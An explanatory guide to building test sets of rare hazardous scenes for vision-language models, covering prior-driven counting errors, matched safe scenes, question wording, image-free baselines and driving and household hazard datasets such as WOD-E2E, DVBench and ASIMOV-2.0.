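# Building test sets of rare hazardous scenes for multimodal models

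## Why rare hazards need test sets of their own

A hazard test set is a collection of pictures or video clips of dangerous scenes, each with a question and its correct answer. Testers use it to find out whether a vision-language model (VLM) recognizes the danger. A VLM takes images or video together with text and answers in text. For example, a user might give it a photograph of a street and ask what a driver should watch for. An image encoder inside the model turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model uses those numbers and the question to produce an answer. The language model has usually been trained on an enormous amount of text and has learned regularities from it, such as that chickens have two legs and that roads are mostly clear.

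A wrong caption in a photo album does little harm, but a wrong description can be dangerous when a machine or person acts on it. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a test of hazard recognition on the roads of Bangladesh, describes several driving systems that use language to reach a decision. DriveGPT4 takes in several video frames, generates text and predicts low-level controls, while DriveVLM describes the scene, analyses it and then plans. Language as Cost, a method for mobile robots summarised in *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026), uses a VLM to describe the hazards in view and software to turn the description into a map that penalises routes through dangerous spots. Researchers have also begun to ask VLMs about hazards on building sites, such as whether a worker is standing inside an excavator's swing zone. A similar model monitoring a kitchen could warn a parent that a toddler has reached an open pill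 case.

Each item in a test set consists of a scene, a question about it and an answer key, which gives the answer that counts as correct and the grounds for it. A scene is hazardous if a plausible action, or no action, is likely to lead to harm. For example, an item might have a photograph of a country road at dusk, the question "What should the driver do now?" and the key "Brake, because a deer is standing at the right edge of the lane." A question can ask for more than the hazard's name, as in *BD-HazardVLM*, where a model has to identify the main hazard, tell a latent danger from an immediate one, estimate the severity and recommend a response.

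### Why ordinary scenes hide the failure

Suppose two models run on the same dashboard camera, one that uses the image and one that reports a clear road whatever the image shows. On a thousand frames of clear road, both score 1,000 out of 1,000, so nobody could tell from the scores which model uses the image.

Real models fall somewhere between the two. A model's prior is what its training makes it likely to answer before it takes the image into account. Priors are useful in fog or on a blurred frame, where an informed guess is better than an uninformed one, but they cause errors when they override a clear image. A prior-following error is a wrong answer that states what is usual instead of what the image shows, such as "the road is clear" when a deer is in plain view. This differs from mistaking the deer for a horse, and it is worse for the driver because it sounds exactly like all the correct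 answers before it.

Testers can easily measure how well a model answers questions about an image without seeing it by withholding the image. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) did this with questions about medical images, where random guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 74.1% with the images and 50.0% without them.

The remedy is to test on scenes where the usual answer is wrong. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an ordinary picture the usual count is also the correct one, so accuracy cannot show whether a model counted or recalled. A counterfactual image is changed in one respect to contradict what is usual, so the correct count differs from the recalled one. If a picture shows a dog with a fifth leg, for example, a model that answers "four" has not counted the legs correctly.

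### What happened when researchers added a leg

The best-known demonstration is *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), which covers seven kinds of subject: animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and grids with a regular pattern. For the animals, the researchers had a model list 100 familiar species and an image generator make a side view of each, then add one leg. They threw out the poor or debatable results, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They altered the logos in a similar way (adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe, for instance) and produced the more abstract pictures with code. The set contains 1,392 images, counting each picture at three resolutions.

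Each model answered three questions. Two asked for a count in neutral words, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The third was a yes/no question, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The five models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all since superseded. On the yes/no question, all five scored 100% on the unaltered images. On the counterfactual images, their mean score was 25.11%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest at 20.63% and o4-mini highest at 29.61%.

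Part of the drop between those two figures may come from models tending to answer "yes". The correct answer was "yes" for every original and "no" for every counterfactual, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100% on the originals and 0% on the counterfactuals. VLMs do lean towards "yes", which is why Alzahrani and colleagues left yes-or-no questions out of their own test.

The counting questions do not have this weakness, and the models did worse on them. Mean accuracy on the altered images was 17.05%, and 75.70% of all answers matched the usual answer, which Vo and colleagues had recorded in advance. The optical illusions raise the mean because they are two-way questions, so guessing gets about half of them right. The other six subjects average about 11%, and accuracy on the animals alone was 2.12%.

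To check whether the models could make out the extra leg, Vo and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model whose internals they could read. A simple classifier trained on the output of its image encoder told four-legged from five-legged animals 95.26% of the time, while the complete model managed 49.71%, no better than chance. The encoder's output contained the information about the extra leg, but that information had no effect on the answer. This is only one small model, and commercial models may fail in other ways, but the result counts against the idea that sharper images alone would fix the problem. Changing the resolution also made little difference.

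When Vo and colleagues cut the subject out of its background, or redrew the abstract pictures with the background removed or very different, counting accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. A familiar background seems to prompt the usual answer. This matters for hazard test sets because a close-up of an open pill case on a white table leaves out the clutter that makes the case easy to miss in a living room.

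Changing the prompt did not help much either. An instruction to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image added 1.87 points, and a request to double-check added 2.70.

Averages could still hide a split between easy originals and hard counterfactuals. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 197 matched pairs from the same benchmark individually. A small Qwen model from Alibaba counted correctly on 138 of the originals and 6 of the altered versions. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same number after the edit.

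### How far the result carries over to hazards

Models sometimes answer from the image even when it contradicts what they have learned to expect. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) showed three small open models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked "What color is this strawberry?" All three stayed above 80% accuracy, and LLaVA-Next scored 81.74% on the recoloured objects against 82.09% on the normal ones. Recolouring changes the whole object, while a fifth leg is a detail. The researchers had also looked for photographs on white backgrounds, which, given what Vo and colleagues found, probably made the task easier. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on what changes, how large the change is and what surrounds it, so nobody can infer the rate for deer or pill cases from the rate for legs.

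Many hazards are small details in otherwise ordinary scenes. A deer at eighty metres, for example, is a few brown pixels in a road scene. *Vision and Language* (2026), a study of VLMs in driving safety, found that matching single video frames against descriptions of hazards was unreliable when the hazard was small, confined to one part of the frame, or brief, like flashing emergency lights.

Newer models have improved unevenly. On the benchmark of Vo and colleagues, the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists 28.0% for GPT-5.2 and 77.4% for ByteDance's own Seed2.0 Pro, but it does not specify which questions the scores cover. On the new counterfactual images of Alzahrani and colleagues, 16 more recent models averaged 49.5%, while people scored 97.5%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score of the 16 on the ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones.

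A prior can also cause false alarms. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested two small open models on 355 pairs of construction scenes. Within each pair, the site, the excavator and the worker's appearance stayed the same, and only the worker's position changed, from near the machine to well clear of it. The models classified 74% and 100% of the safe, distant scenes as hazardous. Removing the worker lowered the first model's rate to 11%. Both models were sensitive to distance, giving the near scene the higher hazard score in 79% and 73% of pairs, but a worker and an excavator in the same picture were usually enough to produce the answer "hazard".

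A test set made only of dangerous scenes would give full marks to a model that always raises an alarm. It therefore also needs matched safe scenes, which show the same scene without the hazard or with a harmless lookalike in its place. False alarms also cause problems in practice. A robot that treats everything suspicious as dangerous takes needless detours, and a site manager who gets a warning about every worker will presumably stop reading the warnings.

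### Why random sampling fails

A test set of scenes drawn at random from camera recordings gives an accurate picture of ordinary use, but almost no information about hazards, because hazards are rare.

Suppose 3 scenes in 10,000 are hazardous, or 0.03%, which is also the order of magnitude that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, has given for unusual driving scenes. A random sample of 10,000 scenes then contains, on average,

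10,000 × 0.0003 = 3 hazardous scenes.

If 0.03% of scenes are hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 will contain three hazardous scenes on average, but the chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.0003) raised to the power of 10,000, or about 5%. Three scenes are also too few to estimate reliably how often a model misses hazards, since a model that misses half of them still has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right.

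Overall accuracy can rank a model that misses every hazard above one that catches them all. On a test set of 10,000 road scenes, three of them hazardous, a model that always reports a clear road is wrong three times and scores 99.97%. A model that catches all three hazards but raises ten false alarms scores 99.90%.

Enlarging a random sample adds hazardous scenes slowly. To expect 300 of them, a tester needs a million random scenes, and someone has to look at each one to find the hazards. At ten seconds a scene, that takes nearly 2,800 hours. If deer make up one hazard in fifty, the million scenes contain about six deer. Taking more frames from video does not solve the problem, because thirty consecutive frames of one deer show a single event.

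### Where the scenes come from instead

Testers therefore find or make hazardous scenes, mainly in five ways. They can collect real incidents and near misses from sources such as crash records and dashboard cameras. They can edit a hazard into an ordinary photograph and use the original as the matched safe scene. They can build the scene in a simulator, where procedural generation (a program that varies positions, weather and lighting by rule) turns one design into thousands of scenes. They can generate video with a world model, a model that predicts how a scene will develop. Or they can run an adversarial search, which automatically looks for scenes on which a given model fails.

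All of these depart from random sampling. A set rich in hazards cannot by itself show how often a model will fail in daily use, because it doesn't reflect how often each hazard occurs. Three other problems can also make the score harder to interpret.

Editing, rendering or generating an image can leave artifacts, which are traces that a real camera image would not contain. If every pasted deer has a slightly too sharp outline, a model may respond to the outline, and its score will not show how well it detects deer on a real road. Image generators can also draw the familiar version of an object instead of the one requested. When Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi logo with five rings, the generator often drew the usual four. An answer key copied from the instruction would list five, so a model that correctly counted four would be marked wrong.

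Hazards missing from a test set are hard to notice because builders include what they have seen or can imagine, and nothing in the set shows what they left out. A model can pass every item on deer, cyclists and fallen ladders and still fail on a mattress sliding off a roof rack if nobody thought to include one.

Finally, contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated test measures memory instead of perception, and publishing a test set makes contamination more likely. Vo and colleagues' images are public, so a high score on them in 2026 could reflect better use of the image or earlier training on the same pictures, and we couldn't tell which from the score alone.

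## Choosing the hazards and writing the questions and answers

Before any images exist, the builder has to decide what the test should measure, which hazards to include, what to ask about them and which answers to accept. These choices need care because one badly worded question can spoil every image that goes with it.

### What the score should show

A testable claim about hazard recognition names a system, a place of use and a harm, as in "On rural two-lane roads in daylight, this dashboard assistant notices stationary objects that the car would otherwise hit." "This model recognizes hazards" is too broad to test. With the narrower claim, the builder of the test set can leave out motorways and house fires, and readers know that a high score is not evidence about driving in fog.

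An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, Song, Hu and colleagues define critical scenarios in relation to this domain, but they include situations near its boundary and just outside it. Cars do end up in such situations, as in a March 2025 crash from their survey in which a Xiaomi SU7 using its highway autopilot hit the barriers of a work zone. A test for a motorway assistant should therefore contain some roadworks, even if the manual tells drivers to take over there.

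*BD-HazardVLM* uses single photographs, which do not show how fast anything is moving. Its labels for the timing and severity of a risk are therefore judgments from visible evidence and cannot be estimates of the time left before a collision.

### Listing the hazards

Describing each hazard along six dimensions (object, position, motion, visibility, setting and consequence) is more useful than listing objects such as "deer, pills, excavator", since a deer grazing behind a fence endangers nobody. For example, a deer (object) at the edge of the lane (position) walks towards the road (motion), half hidden by a hedge (visibility), on a country road at dusk (setting), and a car could hit it at speed (consequence). These descriptions also make it easier to spot gaps in the list, such as forty deer in full view and none behind a hedge. Even five values on each dimension give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations,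 which is too many to cover, so the builder has to pick the ones that matter for the claim.

For moving hazards, it helps to record both when the hazard becomes visible and when it becomes dangerous, because a warning is most useful between those two moments. For example, a dog on a lead on the pavement is visible, and it becomes dangerous when it runs into the road. The COOOL collection of about 200 road videos, which *Vision and Language* uses, marks both moments.

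The hazards should also vary in severity, because models seem to fail differently on minor and fatal ones. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models detect unsafe actions in the home, grades hazards from minor to fatal. For minor hazards, the rate of overlooked objects was 65.5% for a Qwen3 model and 48.0% for GPT-5.1. Fatal hazards were easier to see, but models made more errors in reasoning about what would happen next, with the rate rising to 17.2% for the Qwen3 model. A test set made only of dramatic scenes would mostly miss the failures to notice objects.

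The entries can come from operating conditions, accident statistics and expert analysis. Going through the operating conditions yields the obvious entries (night, rain, school hours). Accident statistics show which harms are common. In US construction, for instance, 1,034 workers died in 2024, and Zhou cites the 39% share of transport and contact incidents as a reason to study workers near excavators. Lists built from crash datasets will have the same gaps as the data. Song and colleagues derived thirty driving scenarios from such datasets, but they warn that the datasets under-represent rural hazards and combinations of bad conditions.

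Records of human accidents may also leave out things that are difficult only for machines. Three of the seven crashes in the survey by Song and colleagues involved a Tesla on Autopilot hitting a white truck, and in one of them the system had misclassified the truck's cargo container as sky. Experts who know how cameras and models fail can add such cases, and the ISO 21448 standard describes a way to look for them for road vehicles.

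*TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derived its types of household hazard from pictures, sorting 12,720 mentions of hazards in household scenes into 64 types in 12 groups. It merged two descriptions into one type only if they called for the same remedy, so "wet floor" and "slippery tile" were merged, while "overloaded power strip" and "electricity near water" stayed separate. This sensible rule stops synonyms from lengthening the list. However, OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the hazard descriptions and people then audited them, so a hazard that GPT-4o tends to overlook may be missing from the list.

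Builders also need to distinguish dangerous scenes from unusual ones. A sofa on a lawn is odd but harmless, while a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a stove is a common hazard. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) labelled 610 generated images as safe, unusual, hazardous, or both unusual and hazardous. When they had six models reason step by step, the models caught 96% to 99% of the hazardous images, but only 60% to 73% of the images they flagged as hazardous were correctly flagged. The researchers concluded that models often mistake unusual scenes for dangerous ones. If every hazard in a test set is also unusual, a model can score well by flagging anything unusual.

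### What to ask

Models can score very differently on the same pictures depending on the question. *BD-HazardVLM* put several questions to three small open models about the same 500 road scenes. On whether a major hazard was present, the models scored between 88.0% and 89.2%, but always answering "yes" would score 89.0%, because 445 of the scenes contain one. When the models had to pick the main hazard from twelve categories, none reached 40%. The model with the best overall score on severity, 61.2%, did not recognize any of the 58 high-severity scenes.

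Some of the drop probably comes from the answer key. Fewer than 2% of the models' lists of recommended actions matched the key exactly, but a model that answers "slow down, keep your distance" when the key has "slow down, prepare to brake" is hardly wrong. For timing, the key lists the risk as "latent" in 404 scenes, so a model that always chose "latent" would have scored 80.8%, yet the three models scored between 1.6% and 12.4%. They may well have applied the label differently from the annotators.

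A multiple-choice question about the type of hazard tests more than a yes/no question if the wrong options are believable. For the wrong options, Yu and colleagues used hazards that were plausible in the room but that nothing in the picture supported. The options should also include "no hazard", because without it the model can infer from the question that something is wrong. *SafeBuild-Bench* (2026), a construction test with 19 categories, includes this option.

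Naming the hazard gives away even more. "Is the pill case next to the child open?" tells the model where to look and what danger to look for. A parent who knew enough to ask that would not need the model. Zhou asked whether "the visible worker" was inside or close to the excavator's working zone. One of the two models, InternVL3.5, answered "hazard" for all 355 scenes from which Zhou had removed every worker. It gave the same answer for 52% of ordinary photographs that showed a worker but no excavator.

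Zhou had a good reason for the wording, to test a precise spatial judgment. Taking words out did not help. When Zhou blanked out the words for the worker and the excavator in the other model's input, that model called every distant, safe scene hazardous. The effect of a wording is hard to predict, so builders should try several on a small sample. *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Zhou's and pairs its 1,200 generated scenes with requests that sound harmless. For example, a picture of a stove with a tea towel across the burner might be paired with "How do I heat this soup?"

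Asking what to do comes closest to what a driver or robot needs, but it tests perception and planning together. If a model answers "carry on" in front of a deer, it may have missed the deer, or detected it and predicted that it would stay put. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) reports much lower accuracy on hazard and action questions at junctions, and attributes this mainly to poor judgment about what the models had recognized, which action questions alone could not have shown.

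*Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) tested models in two steps. A model first had to say whether a scene was dangerous or safe, and it was asked for the right response only if it correctly recognized an emergency. One picture showed a small girl reaching for a hot kettle. One model correctly called the scene dangerous but then advised checking that the kettle was plugged in, a mistake that the yes/no question alone would have missed.

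Asking for a free description ("What should I know about this scene?") gives the model no hints and is closest to how people use these models. The answers are also the hardest to score, because a model can list ten things without making the important one stand out. A reasonable compromise is to ask for a description first and ask the narrower questions in separate conversations, so that no question gives away the answer to another.

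### The matched safe scene

If every dangerous scene has a matched safe scene, a model that always warns scores 50% and gets no pair entirely right.

Choi and colleagues built their test, VERI, on this idea. It has 100 pairs of generated images covering accidents, medical emergencies and natural disasters. Each pair matches an emergency with a safe lookalike, such as a person who needs resuscitation and a training session with a mannequin. The 17 models tested identified 70% to 100% of the emergencies, but they also classified 31% to 96% of the safe scenes as dangerous. All 17 misclassified seven of the safe scenes, including a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen. Four of the models were also tested on 25 pairs of real photographs and showed the same pattern, so image generation alone is unlikely to have caused it.

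A model's false alarm rate depends partly on how the question is worded. When Choi and colleagues told four models to choose "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more emergencies. Indukuri and colleagues later ran other models on the same images with a longer prompt that defined hazards and anomalies separately, and accuracy was higher on average than with the original question.

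Models can also err towards calling images safe. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) made the 1,510 image pairs in *SafetyPairs* to test whether models can apply a written policy on harmful images. They started from real photographs that broke the policy and had an image editor remove the offending detail. They found this easier than making safe images unsafe, because an unsafe image usually has one thing wrong with it, while a safe image can be made unsafe in many ways. Still, 72% of the edits failed an automatic check, and people rejected 23% of the rest. The eight models tested scored between 57.9% and 73.0%, and their most common error was to call both images safe. Choi and colleagues found the opposite tendency, which is a good reason to use pairs, since they expose errors in both directions.

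If the safe scenes in a test set lack the object that creates the hazard, the test can miss a model's false alarms. In photographs from Zhou's sources, a small Qwen model classified 98% of scenes with a worker close to an excavator as hazardous, but only 2% of scenes with a worker and no excavator. Zhou then tested it on 140 other photographs that all showed both a worker and an excavator, half of them breaking the safety rule and half complying with it. The model flagged 65 of the 70 violations but cleared only 8 of the 70 compliant scenes.

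The two images in a pair should also have the same editing history. In SafetyPairs, every unsafe image is an original photograph and every safe image has been edited, so traces of editing appear only in the images labeled safe. Zhou avoided this by pasting the worker into both scenes.

### Checking the questions

Several people should label each scene independently before they discuss it. Indukuri and colleagues did this and dropped images on which they still disagreed after discussion. For *BD-HazardVLM*, four students each labelled a quarter of the images alone, and two of them then reviewed the whole set. A reviewer who can see an existing label may be inclined to accept it, and this procedure doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

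People who have not seen the answer key should then take the test. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, ICCV 2025) presents a benchmark called DriveBench. People scored 93.3% on its multiple-choice questions about what another vehicle was doing, but only 69.5% on questions about what the camera car would do next. When people score that low, a model's mistakes may be due to the question, since a single frame often isn't enough to tell what the car will do next.

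Scenes with two defensible answers must be excluded, but it is easy to exclude too much. Xie and colleagues left out cases that were confusing at first glance, such as a turning car recognizable only by its indicator light or half hidden behind another. That suited their aim of studying average cases, but a hazard test is often meant to cover small and half-hidden objects. A better rule is to drop a scene if careful people disagree after studying it at full size, and to keep it if they agree, even if they needed time.

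The last check is to ask every question without the image. For DriveBench, Xie and colleagues tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on driving questions with clean images and with 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and camera failure. People's accuracy fell sharply on the damaged images, while most models' accuracy hardly changed. That stability may come from answering without the image rather than from robustness. When the researchers replaced the images with black frames, GPT-4o scored 59.5% on the questions about other vehicles, compared with 59.0% with the clean images. Other models did depend on the image, and the largest Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5%.

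The questions helped the models guess because they gave an object's position in the frame, and a car in the middle of the front camera's view is usually going straight ahead. In the original dataset, "going ahead" was also the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the camera car's next move, so Xie and colleagues rebalanced it. They also found that many models became less accurate when the question mentioned the damage, partly because the models began to reply that the image did not allow an answer. In real fog that reply may be correct, so a hazard test with degraded images should offer it as an option.

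The check is still necessary with newer models. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 57.1% on the video benchmark MMVU without seeing any video. It also found that models that at first refuse to answer without a picture often answer after a slight change to the prompt, so a builder who counts refusals as wrong answers will overrate the questions. Models can also guess correctly by luck, so *MMGist* (2026) samples eight text-only answers to each question. For comparison, on the well-controlled questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models scored 40% to 69% with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

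Matched pairs limit how well a model can score by guessing. Both scenes have the same question and options but different correct answers. Suppose that, without the image, a model gives the hazardous scene's answer with probability *p* and the safe scene's answer with probability *q*. Since *p* + *q* cannot exceed 1, its expected accuracy over the pair, (*p* + *q*)/2, cannot exceed 50%. A clearly higher score without images means that the wording of the question or options differs between the two scenes.

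### One item from start to finish

For the claim about the dashboard assistant on rural roads, suppose the accident records include several collisions with fallen loads just past a crest. The builder chooses a wooden pallet in the car's own lane, 80 metres ahead, at midday on a dry road. The crest hides the pallet's lower half, but the upper half has to be visible because no model could report a pallet that was completely hidden.

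The distance determines the answer key. At 80 km/h a car covers 22.2 metres a second. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², both assumed values, it needs

22.2 × 1.5 + 22.2² / (2 × 7) ≈ 68.5 metres

to stop. That leaves 11.5 metres, or about half a second of driving, so "brake now" is the right answer. At 200 metres, "slow down and watch" would be just as defensible. Since a photograph doesn't show the car's speed, the question has to state it.

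For the safe scene, the builder places the same pallet, at the same size and height in the picture, leaning against a fence in the field beside the road. Both pictures then contain a crest and a pallet, and both have been edited.

In the first draft, the correct action for the safe scene is "keep your speed". Two of three reviewers object that a careful driver eases off before any crest, and they are right. The builder changes that option to "continue, ready to slow down" and rewords the other questions to ask about braking now. The item then looks like this:

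| Question (each begins "You are driving at 80 km/h.") | Pallet in the lane | Pallet in the field |
|---|---|---|
| What matters on the road ahead? | Mentions an object in the lane | Reports no object in the lane |
| Does anything you can see require braking now? | Yes | No |
| What is the main reason to brake now: an animal, an object, an oncoming car, a damaged surface, or no reason? | An object | No reason |
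| What should you do: brake now, overtake, or continue, ready to slow down? | Brake now | Continue, ready to slow down |

Next, the builder runs the questions without the pictures. If the model mostly answers "yes, brake", the wording suggests danger and needs another revision. If it answers "no" and "continue", the builder records these as the usual answers. If a model is later shown the pallet in the lane and still answers "no", its free description helps the builder locate the fault. A description that leaves out the pallet probably indicates a prior-following error. If the description mentions a pallet in the lane, the model detected the object but misjudged the danger.

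## Collecting real incidents and near misses

Accident records gave the idea for the pallet item, but the builder would still have to make the picture. A recording of a real incident avoids that step. It contains nothing pasted or rendered, so a model can't respond to traces of editing, and nobody can object that the scene would never happen. It is hard to find the incidents among millions of miles of uneventful driving, and then to work out what the search has missed.

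### From six million miles to a few thousand clips

Waymo described one such search in detail in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The resulting dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each from Waymo's own driving logs, some recorded with a person driving and some with the car driving itself. The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, but clips of that number and length add up to about 22. Eight cameras cover every direction at ten frames a second. The dataset is meant for end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path, so the answers are paths rather than sentences.

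Waymo's systems had already labelled the logs automatically with detected objects, their movements, a map and a prediction of what each road user would do next. Xu and colleagues first searched these labels, using rules they wrote to find scenes such as pedestrians crossing where visibility is poor or a vehicle cutting across the car's lane. Other rules find cyclists losing control, animals, flooded roads, people in uniform directing traffic, or an open car door in a narrow street. For a category called "Spotlight", they used Google's Gemini model to search the database for particular rare objects. There are eleven categories, including one for scenes that don't fit the others.

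In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs, the rules flagged 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then reviewed the flagged material and kept 30% of it:

6,888 × 0.30 ≈ 2,066 miles, or about 0.03% of the total.

The 0.03% that Xu and colleagues treat as the frequency of such scenes in daily driving is the share of miles that the rules flagged and the reviewers accepted. The review shows how often the rules raised a false alarm, but finding out how much they missed would require someone to check at least a sample of the other 6,384,124 miles. If one in 10,000 of those miles also contained an unusual scene, the rules would have missed 638 miles, nearly a third as much as they found. The figure also isn't a rate of hazards, since merging onto a freeway or meeting a group of cyclists can qualify.

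The largest groups are scenes at intersections, scenes with debris or animals, and scenes with pedestrians. The car goes straight ahead in most clips, which includes emergency braking, and turns in about 30%. To compare WOD-E2E with other datasets, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the front-camera footage for rarity on a scale from 0 to 100. WOD-E2E scored highest, averaging about 93 for its rarest tenth. The comparison is not fully independent, because a Gemini model had also helped choose some of the clips.

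### How Waymo's raters grade an answer

A labeller first chooses the critical moment in the clip, when the car has to make a decision. A prediction model then generates up to 64 paths the car could take over the next five seconds, and software narrows these down to a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. A labeller picks three of these, including at least one good path. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficient driving, and raters can deduct more when several faults occur together. The best path in each scene scored at least 6, the minimum for safe and feasible driving.

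A model's path receives the grade of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At speeds of 11 metres a second or more, "close enough" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Beyond those limits the grade drops quickly. For example, a path that is 1.2 metres to the side of a path graded 10 after three seconds earns

10 × 0.1^(1.2/1.0 − 1) ≈ 6.3.

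The model's final score is the best result from any of the three rated paths, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

The minimum score of 4 makes serious errors hard to see. In one scene, all three rated paths turned left and the model turned right, but it still received a 4. A path straight into an obstacle would score no lower. The methods with published reports averaged between about 7.5 and 8.0, and those averages don't show how many of the paths were dangerous.

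A bigger limitation for testing a VLM is that a path, like an answer about what to do, doesn't show what the model recognized, so the builder still has to write the questions and answers about the hazard. The labellers' written reasons for choosing the critical moment would be a useful starting point. Waymo has released the grades for the 479 validation clips but reserved the test clips' grades for its 2025 competition.

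### Three other road collections

*Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CODA-LM, which adds text to 9,768 real road scenes from CODA, a 2022 collection of unusual objects on the road. OpenAI's GPT-4V drafted the descriptions, explanations of why each object mattered, and driving advice, and people revised them. GPT-4V tended to focus on conspicuous objects and leave out minor ones, so the researchers had it go through seven object categories one at a time.

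Reviewers can easily overlook something that is missing from a draft. In CODA-LM, GPT-4V drafted the answer key, and the scoring instructions penalized models for mentioning objects that were not in it. If GPT-4V and the reviewer had both overlooked a dog, a model that reported the dog would have scored lower. GPT-4V was also one of the models tested, and it had the highest scores for general description (57.5 out of 100) and driving advice (63.3). Some of that lead may come from having drafted the key.

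DVBench uses recordings of actual crashes from SHRP 2, a US study that put cameras, radar and accelerometers in more than 3,300 vehicles between 2010 and 2013 and recorded over a million hours of everyday driving. Analysts identified the crashes and near-crashes and recorded 75 details about each. In *Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) used these details to produce about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on 4,000 five-second clips. Half the clips show normal driving, 40% a crash and 10% a near-crash. All of them come from 2,000 recordings of safety-critical events, so the normal clips apparently show the same drives at a quieter moment, which is an easy way to get matched safe scenes without editing.

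The clips are only 432 pixels wide. Assuming the lens covers 60 degrees, a deer 1.5 metres long would be about eight pixels wide at 80 metres, so a wrong answer about a distant hazard may be due to the video's low resolution. Zeng and colleagues tested 14 open models, now outdated, and counted an answer as correct only if the model still chose it whenever they reordered the options. The best model scored 35.7%.

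KITScenes LongTail, the newest of these collections, contains 1,000 nine-second scenes that Wagner, Taş and colleagues recorded over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest (*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, 2026). They chose routes with many construction zones and intersections, and picked out road closures, accidents and bad weather. They also included whatever was uncommon in nuScenes, an established driving dataset in which about 88% of scenes take place by day and nobody drives much faster than 60 km/h. Driving at night and overtaking at over 100 km/h therefore both count as "long-tail", although neither is rare on German roads. Reviewers of a test set need to know what its scenes are rare compared with.

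Each scene comes with an instruction, such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and three reference paths, which range from expert driving, worth 10 points, to a crash, worth 0. Annotators drew the crash paths by hand. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026), a design guide, explains that comparison with a single expert's path ignores other equally valid manoeuvres.

Wagner and colleagues also compared what models wrote with the paths they planned. Depending on the model, the two disagreed in 50% to 97% of the scenes. One model wrote that part of its lane was closed and that it would slow down and steer left, then planned a path straight ahead at the same speed. For eight of the ten models, a path computed from the written plan was better on average than the path the model planned. Scoring only the text could therefore make a driving system look safer than it is, and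 scoring only the paths could hide the fact that a model had recognized a hazard.

| Dataset | Source of the scenes | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODA-LM (2024) | An existing collection of unusual road objects | 9,768 images, 500 of them for testing | Descriptions, reasons and driving advice |
| DVBench (2025) | Everyday driving in the US, 2010–2013 | 4,000 clips of 5 seconds | About 10,000 multiple-choice questions |
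| WOD-E2E (2025) | Waymo's driving logs | 4,021 clips of 20 seconds, 1,505 of them for testing | Scene category and graded paths |
| KITScenes LongTail (2026) | Research drives in south-western Germany | 1,000 clips of 9 seconds, 400 of them for testing | Instructions, reference paths and experts' reasoning |

Wagner and colleagues write that WOD-E2E provides only the camera images for the current moment, whereas Xu and colleagues describe continuous video. Anyone planning to write test questions about motion should check the dataset's files first.

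### From hospital reports to generated scenes

Hospitals record accidents that happen in people's kitchens, where no fleet of cameras is filming. The US National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) collects around 500,000 reports a year from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals, chosen to represent the country. Each report includes a diagnosis, some details about the patient and a short account of the accident. In one account, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

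*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used these reports to build ASIMOV-2.0, a safety test for robots and assistants that replaced the first ASIMOV from earlier that year. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, took reports from 2023 and rebalanced them so that common diagnoses would not crowd out the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned a report into a short scenario and proposed something a robot might do, such as telling the grandmother. A second model, acting as critic, checked whether the scenario was clear and close to the report, and whether the action was too obviously safe or unsafe. The first model revised its draft until the quality was high enough. For the video part, it also wrote prompts for Veo 3, Google's video generator, which produced five- to ten-second clips of a safe situation becoming dangerous.

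Five people answered the safety questions for each scenario and each video, and the researchers dropped items on which the answers differed too much. They also removed videos that looked unreal or broke the laws of physics. One question asked for the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury, and the researchers kept a video only if the standard deviation of the five answers was below one second. This rule probably favours sudden accidents, because people can agree more easily on when a falling pan becomes impossible to catch than on the last moment to stop a toddler wandering towards a pill case.

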